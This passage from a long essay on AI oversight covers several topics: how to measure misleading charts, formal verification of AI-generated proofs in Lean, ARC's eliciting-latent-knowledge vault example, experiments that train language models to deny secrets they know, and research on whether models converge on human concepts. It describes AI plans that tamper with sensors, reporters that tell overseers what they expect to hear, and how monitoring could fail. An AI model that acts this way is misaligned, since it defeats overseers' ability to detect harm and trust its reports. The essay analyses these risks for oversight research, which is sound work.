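An overseer can estimate E(a) without seeing the plan. He sends the April chart to fifty clients, asks them what the fund returned last year and compares their answers with the accounts. This is the goat test applied to beliefs. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* favours the same general approach. Because people can mislead someone without thinking about how to deceive him, the post suggests watching for the specific bad outcome and stopping the system when that outcome begins. However, the survey can miss false beliefs it doesn't ask about. A chart could leave clients right about the return but badly wrong about the risk.

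Researchers might also find the deception inside the system. To mislead people reliably, a planner has to represent what they will believe, whether or not it has a name for beliefs, and researchers could look for that representation. They could ask the fund's system to predict again with one fact changed, namely that the clients have already read about the first quarter in a newspaper. If the predicted share who stay after the April chart falls from 95 to 70 percent, then £25,000 of its score depended on ignorance. In general,

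G(a) = S(a) − S(a, if clients knew everything relevant).

For the full-year chart G is zero. Nobody has to find the word "lie", or know how the system represents belief, to compute it.

This reply works well for a planner that tracks what its audience knows, but not every planner does. The fund's system may have learned only that charts with a late starting month correlate with loyal clients. In that case it has no representation of belief to find. The newspaper makes no difference to its prediction, and G is zero even for a chart that misleads almost everyone. But such a system can deceive people only where the old pattern holds, and it would have no basis for answering a client who asks about February. The more capable systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares would have better reason to track what people know. As with charge and storms, anything that predicts people well is likely to find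 some version of the concept of belief.

Finding that version wouldn't be enough to justify an alarm, since honest teachers also predict what their listeners will believe. The monitor would have to compare the system's prediction of people's beliefs with its own estimate of the truth. Someone would also have to decide which facts are relevant. For example, a client might leave his fund if he knew that a rival was cheaper, but his fund hasn't deceived him by failing to mention it.

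### Proofs that nobody has read

The survey's policy is to judge a plan by its results and ignore the reasoning behind it. The best test of how far an overseer can follow this policy comes from mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 produced proofs faster than people could read them.

Mathematicians have always had to rely on results they haven't checked themselves, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Many now use Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

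The computer can do this without understanding the proof, because each step is so small. Suppose a proof has established both P and "if P then Q". A rule of logic then permits Q. To check the step, a program only has to confirm that the two Ps match, whether P is about prime numbers or lightning. In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Using the rule means applying the function, and Lean checks that the input has the right type. A long proof consists of many such steps, one inside another.

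A small program called the kernel makes these checks. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), adds in *Lean* that users can export a proof and have it checked independently. This helps because Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false statement through. If the checking is sound, the writer's motives don't matter. A priest who had learned the rules could verify a proof about charge in the same way and catch a physicist who slipped in a false step.

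Formal proofs can be enormous. People spent about 20 work-years writing some 500,000 lines to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Hales, Anthropic's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem generated 13 million lines in 11 days. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about fifteen months to read them. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician reports that his machine ran out of memory when he tried to check the code. He told Anthropic that he could vouch for nothing until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a bigger computer, and the code compiled.

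This kind of checking also catches errors that human experts have missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a 43.1-million-line formalization of a theorem whose original proof took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. In the process, they found an issue in a published argument and had to use a different one.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. The company announced the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and included only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, so readers had to judge most of the proofs without knowing how the model found them. By Xena's count, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent had a complete Lean certificate.

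OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Sign errors are familiar from school algebra, so a vocabulary gap can't explain this failure. The error was probably missed because there was so much text to check. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

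### Reading the statement

Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any attempt to prove it, which would expose the mistake. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but fixed n at 4, a case Fermat proved, Lean would accept a correct proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

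OpenAI's release contains milder cases of this. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture came with code for one of its corollaries.

Some statements are easy to read. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which its users have built and checked over many years. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging there. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general family. Xena's author has met nobody who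 claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This makes sense, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable.

Many mathematicians are unhappy with results they can trust but don't understand. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a rejoinder by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so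 formally verified machine proofs give them more results to work with. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that knowing a theorem is true differs from knowing why, but objects that universities and journals were rewarding output over understanding long before AI.

For oversight, Nguyen is right as long as people can read the statements. An engineer who relies on a theorem is just as safe without knowing why it holds. But the medallists also point out that years of training teach people to formulate new questions, and judging whether a formal statement expresses the right question takes much the same skill. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If mathematicians stopped learning the concepts those lines define, they would be in the priest's position again, with a text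 they couldn't follow, and nobody could tell whether the statement was the right one.

### Why nobody can write "good for people" as a theorem

Suppose an overseer demands that every plan come with a Lean proof that it is good for people. The theorem would look something like this:

for every outcome w that plan p can lead to, Good(w).

Lean would accept the line as soon as someone defined "can lead to" and "Good".

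Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions, but none would help much in defining "Good". People disagree about what is good for them, and often don't notice that something matters until they lose it. The overseer could substitute a property he knows how to define. If he chose "every number in the report is accurate" for the fund, the April chart would pass, just as a correct proof passes when n is fixed at 4. "Clients know last year's return to within one percentage point" is better because it excludes the April chart, but it still permits a report that misleads them about risk.

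A successful proof wouldn't reassure him about his definition either, as it does for the finite simple groups. When a definition of "good" leaves out something people need, the theorem usually becomes easier to prove, because more plans count as good. A planner that must find a plan with a valid proof can then choose one that does harm the definition overlooks.

Judging what a plan "can lead to" requires a model of the world. Lean could verify that a plan harms none of the clients in the model, but no proof can establish that real clients behave like the modelled ones. *AGI Ruin* emphasizes this difficulty, which mathematicians largely avoid because a theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on a forecast. Proofs also have no side effects. Fermat's Last Theorem is true however ugly the 13 million lines of its proof are, but the methods a fund uses to keep its clients also affect those clients.

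Narrower guarantees are possible. An overseer can demand proof that a program never transfers more than a fixed sum, or never sends a client a chart covering less than a full year. Like the fifth label on the priests' monitor, each of these rules protects people from a danger that somebody has already understood. To catch other dangers, the overseer still has to watch what happens to people, through surveys, accounts and complaints. That works only if the plan doesn't involve tampering with these sources, as a thief in one thought experiment does when he makes a vault's sensors give false readings.

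## The diamond vault: two translators that pass the same tests

The vault comes from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded to study how to keep AI systems in line with what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's picture and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. The AI then searches for actions whose forecast people would like.

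Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or hang a false picture in front of the camera, and the forecast looks just as good. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the AI would then search for plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing cameras the AI can't fool.

The predictor can't forecast what a tampered camera will show without taking the tampering into account, so in that sense it "knows" about the theft. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report facts like this, which affect its predictions but don't appear in its output. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to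 know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

### Two reporters with the same score

Here z is the predictor's internal state, v is the video it forecasts, and a is the actions. Training could produce either of two reporters.

A *direct translator* uses a function g to convert the predictor's variables, z, into the ones people use, then takes its answer from g(z). Its answer is what the predictor's model implies about the diamond.

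A *human simulator* reports h(v, a), the conclusion a person would draw from the video v and the list of actions a. It ignores everything else in z.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the developers train the reporter on 10,000 questions people can check, then ask it 10,000 more while the vault is in use.

| Case | Questions | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
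| Training: diamond plainly there | 9,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: diamond plainly gone | 1,000 | No | No | No |
| In use: camera shows a real diamond | 9,900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In use: camera fooled, diamond gone | 100 | No | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which here can be the share of answers that disagree with the labels people gave. For both reporters it is

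L = 0 / 10,000 = 0.

Nothing in the data favours the direct translator, and another million questions of the same kind wouldn't change that. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If a trick led the labellers to record a stolen diamond as safe in ten training cases, the simulator would copy their mistakes and keep its loss of zero, while the direct translator would contradict those ten labels and have a loss of 0.1 percent.

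In use, the simulator gives a wrong answer to only 1 percent of the questions in the table, but the vault doesn't choose its plans at random. Suppose the best honest defence has a 97 percent chance of keeping a diamond on the screen, and a photograph taped over the lens has a 99.9 percent chance. A search for the plan most likely to keep a diamond on the screen will pick the photograph, and the simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

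### The priest's questions

Suppose the priest has a machine that forecasts storms by calculating charge, with a reporter that answers questions in his language. Lightning strikes a granary, and he asks what it was. If the reporter is a human simulator, it answers that the god is angry, because the priest would conclude this from the scorched roof. He is satisfied and rates the machine highly.

A direct translator would have trouble with "Is the god angry?", since nothing in the machine's model corresponds to the god's mood. Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside and ask only for honest answers to straightforward questions about concrete things, where one answer is clearly wrong and the model contains the information needed to tell which. "Will this jar kill the man who touches it?" is a question of that kind. The machine's model includes the charge on the foil, so a direct translator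 answers yes. The simulator answers no, because a priest looking at the jar would see foil and glass and no sign of a curse.

The direct translator would therefore save the priest without teaching him any physics. Similarly, people could reject the plan if they learned that the vault's video was false, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. This weakens the lightning analogy's premise that the danger is lost in translation. The priest needs only the answers to a few questions he can already ask, rather than a translation of all the notes, but he also needs some way to tell which translator is answering.

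### A model with no diamond in it

Developers could avoid the problem if they could write the translation g by hand. For some models this would be easy. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at every position (x, y, z), and a person who thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". A short program could search the positions for the diamond and pick the right phrase.

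The program relies on the predictor having an entry for "diamond". If the predictor models the world as atoms, someone has to define which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² carbon atoms, and the definition has to include it even after it is cleaned or scratched, but exclude a good glass copy. *Ontology identification* is the task of matching a model's variables to the ones people use in cases like this, where the model reasons with probabilities over a network of variables that people didn't choose.

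Christiano and colleagues use deep differences in physics as simple examples, such as a machine that models the world as vibrating strings while people model it as particles, but they don't consider them very likely. They also describe a machine that forecasts society from alien principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not look like abstractions. In 2021 they thought language models might already reason partly in this way. How often this happens depends on whether capable systems arrive at human concepts on their own.

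A discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* imagines an extreme case of the mismatch, in which an AI models everything with quantum field theory, the physics in which particles are ripples in fields that fill space. The model includes people, since it simulates the matter they are made of, but the AI never uses "person" or "company" as a step in its reasoning. To give it an instruction in its own terms, someone would have to specify the instruction in terms of fields.

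One reader objected that an AI which talks to people must be able to think in their terms, much as a physicist who knows relativity can still do school mechanics. The reply was that the AI could simulate the results of each sound it might make and choose the sounds that achieve its goal. To pass an exam, it could predict which answers the grader will mark as correct without considering what the questions mean. Such an AI, called a human simulator, would score perfectly as long as there was a real grader to predict. Once the grader left, its answers would depend on whatever physical events had happened to match his judgement, which might be just the movement of air in the room where he sat.

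No computer could run such a model, which limits what the example can prove. A machine with finite resources needs shortcuts, and the concepts "person" and "diamond" are very good ones. The person who gave the reply was playing devil's advocate and mostly agreed with the objector about what real systems will do. Still, the example shows that fluent conversation and accurate forecasts don't prove that a machine uses human concepts.

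Wentworth's post suggests that translation could fail outright because a faithful version of a human concept might be too long in the system's internal language to fit in the system. An interpreter between two general-purpose languages always has a finite length, but it could still be too long for a real network to hold. Wentworth calls this scenario an oversimplification. He thinks the more realistic worry is that the translation is possible but long, so developers would have to instil it very precisely.

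Yudkowsky may be less worried about the diamond itself. A commenter who used to work at MIRI recalls that Yudkowsky expected this problem to get solved during ordinary AI development, because carbon atoms in a diamond are a stable concept. That fits his view that human and AI concepts are most likely to overlap in purely predictive knowledge of nature.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. One player proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the other describes a possible world in which the method produces a dishonest one. They reject the method if even one such world is plausible, however unlikely.

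One proposal is to have a trusted operator run the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the watchers check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the watchers gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough person could check all one hundred flaws and match every label. It would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

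People could try to learn the missing physics, as Kinnersley's audiences did in Philadelphia. AI assistants would do the science and explain it, so that people could correctly label cases they couldn't judge before. But training selects for accurate prediction, and the resulting model may work in ways no one can explain. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more computation to train. If developers don't have enough computation for the explanations, people will understand only part of the physics, and the translator will simulate those people. If people instead adopted the predictor's entire model of the world, they might find that it contained nothing corresponding to the diamond they wanted to ask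 about.

Other proposals accept that both reporters fit the data and try to tip the balance by other means. Training can minimise

L(r) + λC(r),

where C(r) measures how complicated reporter r is and λ sets how much that matters. Since L is zero for both, the simpler reporter wins. At first this seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only a definition of each human concept, while the simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. But the simulator's size depends on people, who stay the same, and the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes 1 billion parameters and the translator 10 million, and the translator grows tenfold with each new generation of predictor. After two generations they are level. After three, the penalty selects the simulator.

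A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would make it work.

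In 2022 the Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that compares pairs of worlds with identical camera pictures, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. The simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying something irrelevant, such as whether it says "yes" or "certainly", and still never mention the theft.

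None of these counterexamples shows that a real system would fail in this way. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the call for entries, says such situations may or may not come up in practice. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### Experiments on language models

Language models let researchers try to extract knowledge from real systems. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. An auditor, also a language model, then tried to guess the secret. Some of its techniques used only the trained model's text, and others used the model's internal states. In all the settings, the techniques that worked best were based on prefilling, in which the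 auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

This result is encouraging about detecting concealment, but it doesn't test for a vocabulary gap, because the secret was an ordinary human concept. The experimenters could also check the auditor's answer because they had planted the secret themselves, whereas in the vault problem nobody has the correct answer to check against.

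According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), earlier work found directions in activation space that carry information about what is true, without using labels for the internal states. A direction is a set of weights, like a probe's, that gives each statement a score. Checking the result raises the same problem as the vault, because a direction for "true" and a direction for "people would call this true" give the same scores on every statement that people judge correctly. The same ambiguity affects any model trained to put activations into English.

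*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using this knowledge by training a language model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, with the level included in the input. In deployment, developers ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. If the model has learned which behaviour better oversight rewards, it may extrapolate beyond the best overseers it trained with. But it may instead extrapolate only to a more careful version of those overseers, like the simulator that checks all one hundred flaws.

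Two papers from June 2026 disagree about how much of this matters for safety. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates the problem formally, using a weather reporter as its example, and stresses that developers can't give feedback on variables they don't observe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that uses one language for both things in its data and hidden causes. Its syntax separates "the diamond is gone" from "someone said that the diamond is gone". The first form can be used to ask for the predictor's own estimate, and the second to ask what a person would say. The paper argues that its safety guarantees don't require a full solution, but acknowledges that the system could hold beliefs that its statements cannot express. Those beliefs would include any that the overseer lacks the vocabulary for, so the unsolved part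 of the problem is the part that matters for the lightning analogy.

### What the Center works on now

In November 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out a plan to classify forecasts by their causes. The predictor usually forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers understood that cause, they could flag any such forecast that had a different one, without having to find the concept "diamond" in the model. By 2024, Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed most of the 2021 approaches as ones the Center no longer pursued.

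The newer plan has stalled too. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, puts it "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Since 2025 the Center has concentrated on a narrower goal, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Sampling means running a network on many inputs and counting what happens, and it works badly for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss it with probability

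(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

The Center wants to estimate such frequencies from the network's parameters, without waiting for an example. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network, a multilayer perceptron, more efficiently than sampling does. It starts from the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. The guarantee holds on average over networks with random parameters, which have learned no concepts that the method could miss. Trained networks have structure that the method would need to account for.

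Finding that structure in a finished model may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that any program could be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient reader would learn more from its code than from watching what it does. If a network's parameters were scrambled this way, seeing all of them would not help. The researcher's answer is to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

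Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an untrusted adviser points it out. The priest would be in that position if a stranger told him the jar was deadly and he had no way to check. Christiano says nobody knows when people will reach that point.

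His plan depends on everything a network does having a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the network was to train, which he gives less than even odds. At present he can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a given type of mathematics problem only by running it. He puts the Center's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

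## Different models compared: do capable systems arrive at the same concepts?

In the vault example, translation would be easy if the predictor already used something close to the human concept of a diamond. The lightning analogy would also be much weaker if capable systems arrived at human concepts on their own, because one of its premises is that such systems replace those concepts with new ones.

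### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth set out the best-known version of this hope in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He claims that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones.

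One of his examples is a gear. It consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. If X is the complete state of the gear, S(X) its angle and Y the state of some distant part of the machine, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X)).

Knowing about the atoms as well doesn't improve the forecast. Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason. When balls bounce around in a box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until the details are useless for prediction. Only quantities that collisions don't change, such as the total energy, remain informative.

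Charge fits this account well. It is conserved, and the pull of a charged metal ball on something a few metres away depends almost entirely on the ball's total charge, whatever its individual electrons are doing. A god's mood doesn't fit, because knowing it would not improve anyone's forecast. But charge was just as natural a concept in the year 1000, when nobody had it. So even if Wentworth is right that capable systems converge, they may converge on concepts humans don't have yet.

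In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth considers what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed badly. Developers couldn't reliably give a system human values, or even instructions, because the system would have no faithful representation of what the words mean. Interpretability would find, at best, weak correlations that break down in new situations. A probe for deception might work on the cases its builders labelled and fail on the first unfamiliar case, and better tools wouldn't help much. Wentworth doesn't expect any of this, but says that in such a world he would find a 99 percent probability of doom reasonable.

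Yudkowsky replied that more of their disagreement is probably about whether machine learning can robustly point a system at any goal its builders choose. He doubts it can, even if the system contains a good enough version of the concept. This doubt is about setting a system's goals, so a monitor that only has to recognise what the system is thinking about would still benefit from shared concepts.

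### Olah's curve

Interpretability might also get easier for a while and then harder. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger attributes this conjecture to Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, but warns that the post is Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's views.

The curve plots how easily people can interpret a model against how capable the model is. It starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple linear regression. It then falls, because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts, so the curve rises again. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until about human level, after which models would use concepts that are "still crisp but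 now quite alien".

Olah had evidence for the rise, but the final fall was a guess about systems that didn't exist. Hubinger suspects that the fall appears only because the curve describes what an unaided human can understand, and that an overseer with AI assistance might continue to understand the systems. The overseer would then have to trust the assistant's translation, which is the vault problem again. If the curve is right, years of successful monitoring before the peak would be poor evidence that monitoring will still work after it.

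### How to compare two models

The activations a model computes for an input can serve as the coordinates of a point. Different models have different numbers of coordinates, and those coordinates mean different things, so comparing them directly is useless. Researchers can instead ask whether both models place the same items close together. Let N_A(i) be the k items nearest to item i in model A, and N_B(i) the k nearest in model B. The models' *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average, over all items, of

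|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

the share of neighbours they have in common. It is 1 if the neighbours always match and 0 if they never do.

In this invented example with k = 1, two physicists and a priest each arrange five things along a line. Each cell gives the item's position and its nearest neighbour.

| Item | Physicist A | Physicist B | Priest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 0, spark | 0, spark | 0, prayer book |
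| Spark | 1, lightning | 5, lightning | 10, jar |
| Charged jar | 3, spark | 12, spark | 11, spark |
| Church bell | 10, prayer book | 40, prayer book | 3, prayer book |
| Prayer book | 12, bell | 41, bell | 2, bell |

The physicists score 5/5 = 1, although their distances don't match. For A, lightning and the spark are closer together than the bell and the prayer book, but for B they are much further apart. Physicist A and the priest score 3/5 = 0.6, well above the 0.25 they would get by chance. An average that high can still hide the one difference that matters for safety. They disagree about the neighbours of lightning and of the spark, and the link between those two would have warned the priest about the jar.

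### Plato, Aristotle and the size of the sample

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and training objectives. They compared 78 vision models and found that those which could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar corresponded to the pictures the vision models represented as similar. But the scores for this match reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement obscured by noise or a poor match.

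They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world. There, certain networks learn to make the similarity between two things a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

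where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lightning and rain occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4, whether the network learned from photographs or from sentences.

The proof assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about an event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data doesn't. For example, a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech. The choice of data also matters, because a network trained only on eighteenth-century sermons would learn to represent lightning and sin as closely related.

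In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and they increase as the lists of activations get longer relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to score high by chance.

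To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeat the whole comparison many times. Let s be the real score and τ a threshold that shuffled scores exceed only about 5 percent of the time. The calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

If s were 0.30 and τ were 0.25, for example, only 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 0.07 would remain.

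Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used global measure, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched the vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks whose whole geometry matched would also have matching neighbours, but the reverse doesn't follow.

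Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this for one vision model and one language model. When it compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure still worked. When the number of neighbours was instead set to 1 percent of the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable.

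Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Longer captions improved agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but agreement then levelled off well below that between two vision models. The models seem to recognise the same broad categories but organise the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that further gains on reasoning benchmarks no longer brought closer agreement with vision models.

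*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Their local measure depends only on which items are related, but their global ones also depend on distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure without distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links two models share. In the invented example, Physicist A and the priest share two of four links, bell to prayer book and spark to jar.

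All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict on this measure too, so convergence extends beyond small neighbourhoods. But when You et al. also required the lengths of the shared links to match closely, less than 6 percent of the original agreement remained, so convergence doesn't extend to exact distances. They used the same 1,024 captioned pictures, so their result doesn't answer the objection about coarseness.

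This is moderately good news for an overseer whose concepts are as broad as "dog" or "car", since capable models probably have similar ones. It is less reassuring when the danger depends on a detail. Almost any coarse map of concepts would place a lightning rod that reaches wet ground close to one that stops a foot short. The experiments also used pictures and captions, which reveal little about concepts like permission, effort or honesty, the kind Yudkowsky worries about most.

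### Concepts that machines share and people lack

Agreement between models doesn't show that people can understand them. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, treat agreement and human understanding as separate questions, because two independently trained systems could converge on a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. In the lightning analogy, even complete agreement between the two physicists wouldn't help the priest understand their concepts.

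A concept that several models share is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. If they share it because it describes something real in the world, people may be able to learn it too, as they learned about charge. But models might also share a concept because they are built alike. For instance, language models read text in chunks, and they might all draw distinctions about those chunks that don't help a human reader.

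*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) provides some evidence on theoretical concepts. It reports training many networks to learn physics from different random starting points. As the networks saw more physical systems, their theories tended to converge, but sometimes the networks split into groups with different theories. On textbook mechanics problems, a network settled on either a Hamiltonian description, based on total energy, or a Lagrangian one, based on the difference between kinetic and potential energy. Physicists can use either to predict the same motion, so correct predictions alone don't reveal which concepts a network uses. On less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description generalised. Harder problems can therefore narrow the choice of theory, as Wentworth would expect. But humans invented both descriptions, and the networks' design drew on both, so the experiment couldn't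 show how often a freer system would invent something else.

### Dogs stay, theories change

Some kinds of concept may be more stable than others. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo separates concepts of things people can perceive, such as dogs and tables, from theoretical concepts about the basic structure of reality. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, a more advanced successor may have no better way to recognize them than by the features people use. Since the ancient Greeks, people have kept roughly the same concept of a dog but have replaced their fundamental theories of physics several times. Del Rivo thinks an AI beyond human level would very likely replace those theories again.

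Del Rivo gives three reasons to expect alien concepts. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and people chose theirs to suit human needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful for hard tasks. Or reality may be so unlike the human picture of it that modeling it better means moving further from that picture. The effort of using more accurate concepts is a reason to expect familiar ones instead, since nobody uses quantum mechanics to aim a cannon, but Del Rivo expects this to matter less as systems get more powerful.

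The lightning example involves both kinds of concept. The priest and the physicist agree that lightning flashed and the bell-ringer died, but they disagree about what connects the two events. If Del Rivo is right, an overseer who has lost track of what causes harm could still describe the harm in familiar terms, but could not tell which plans would lead to it.

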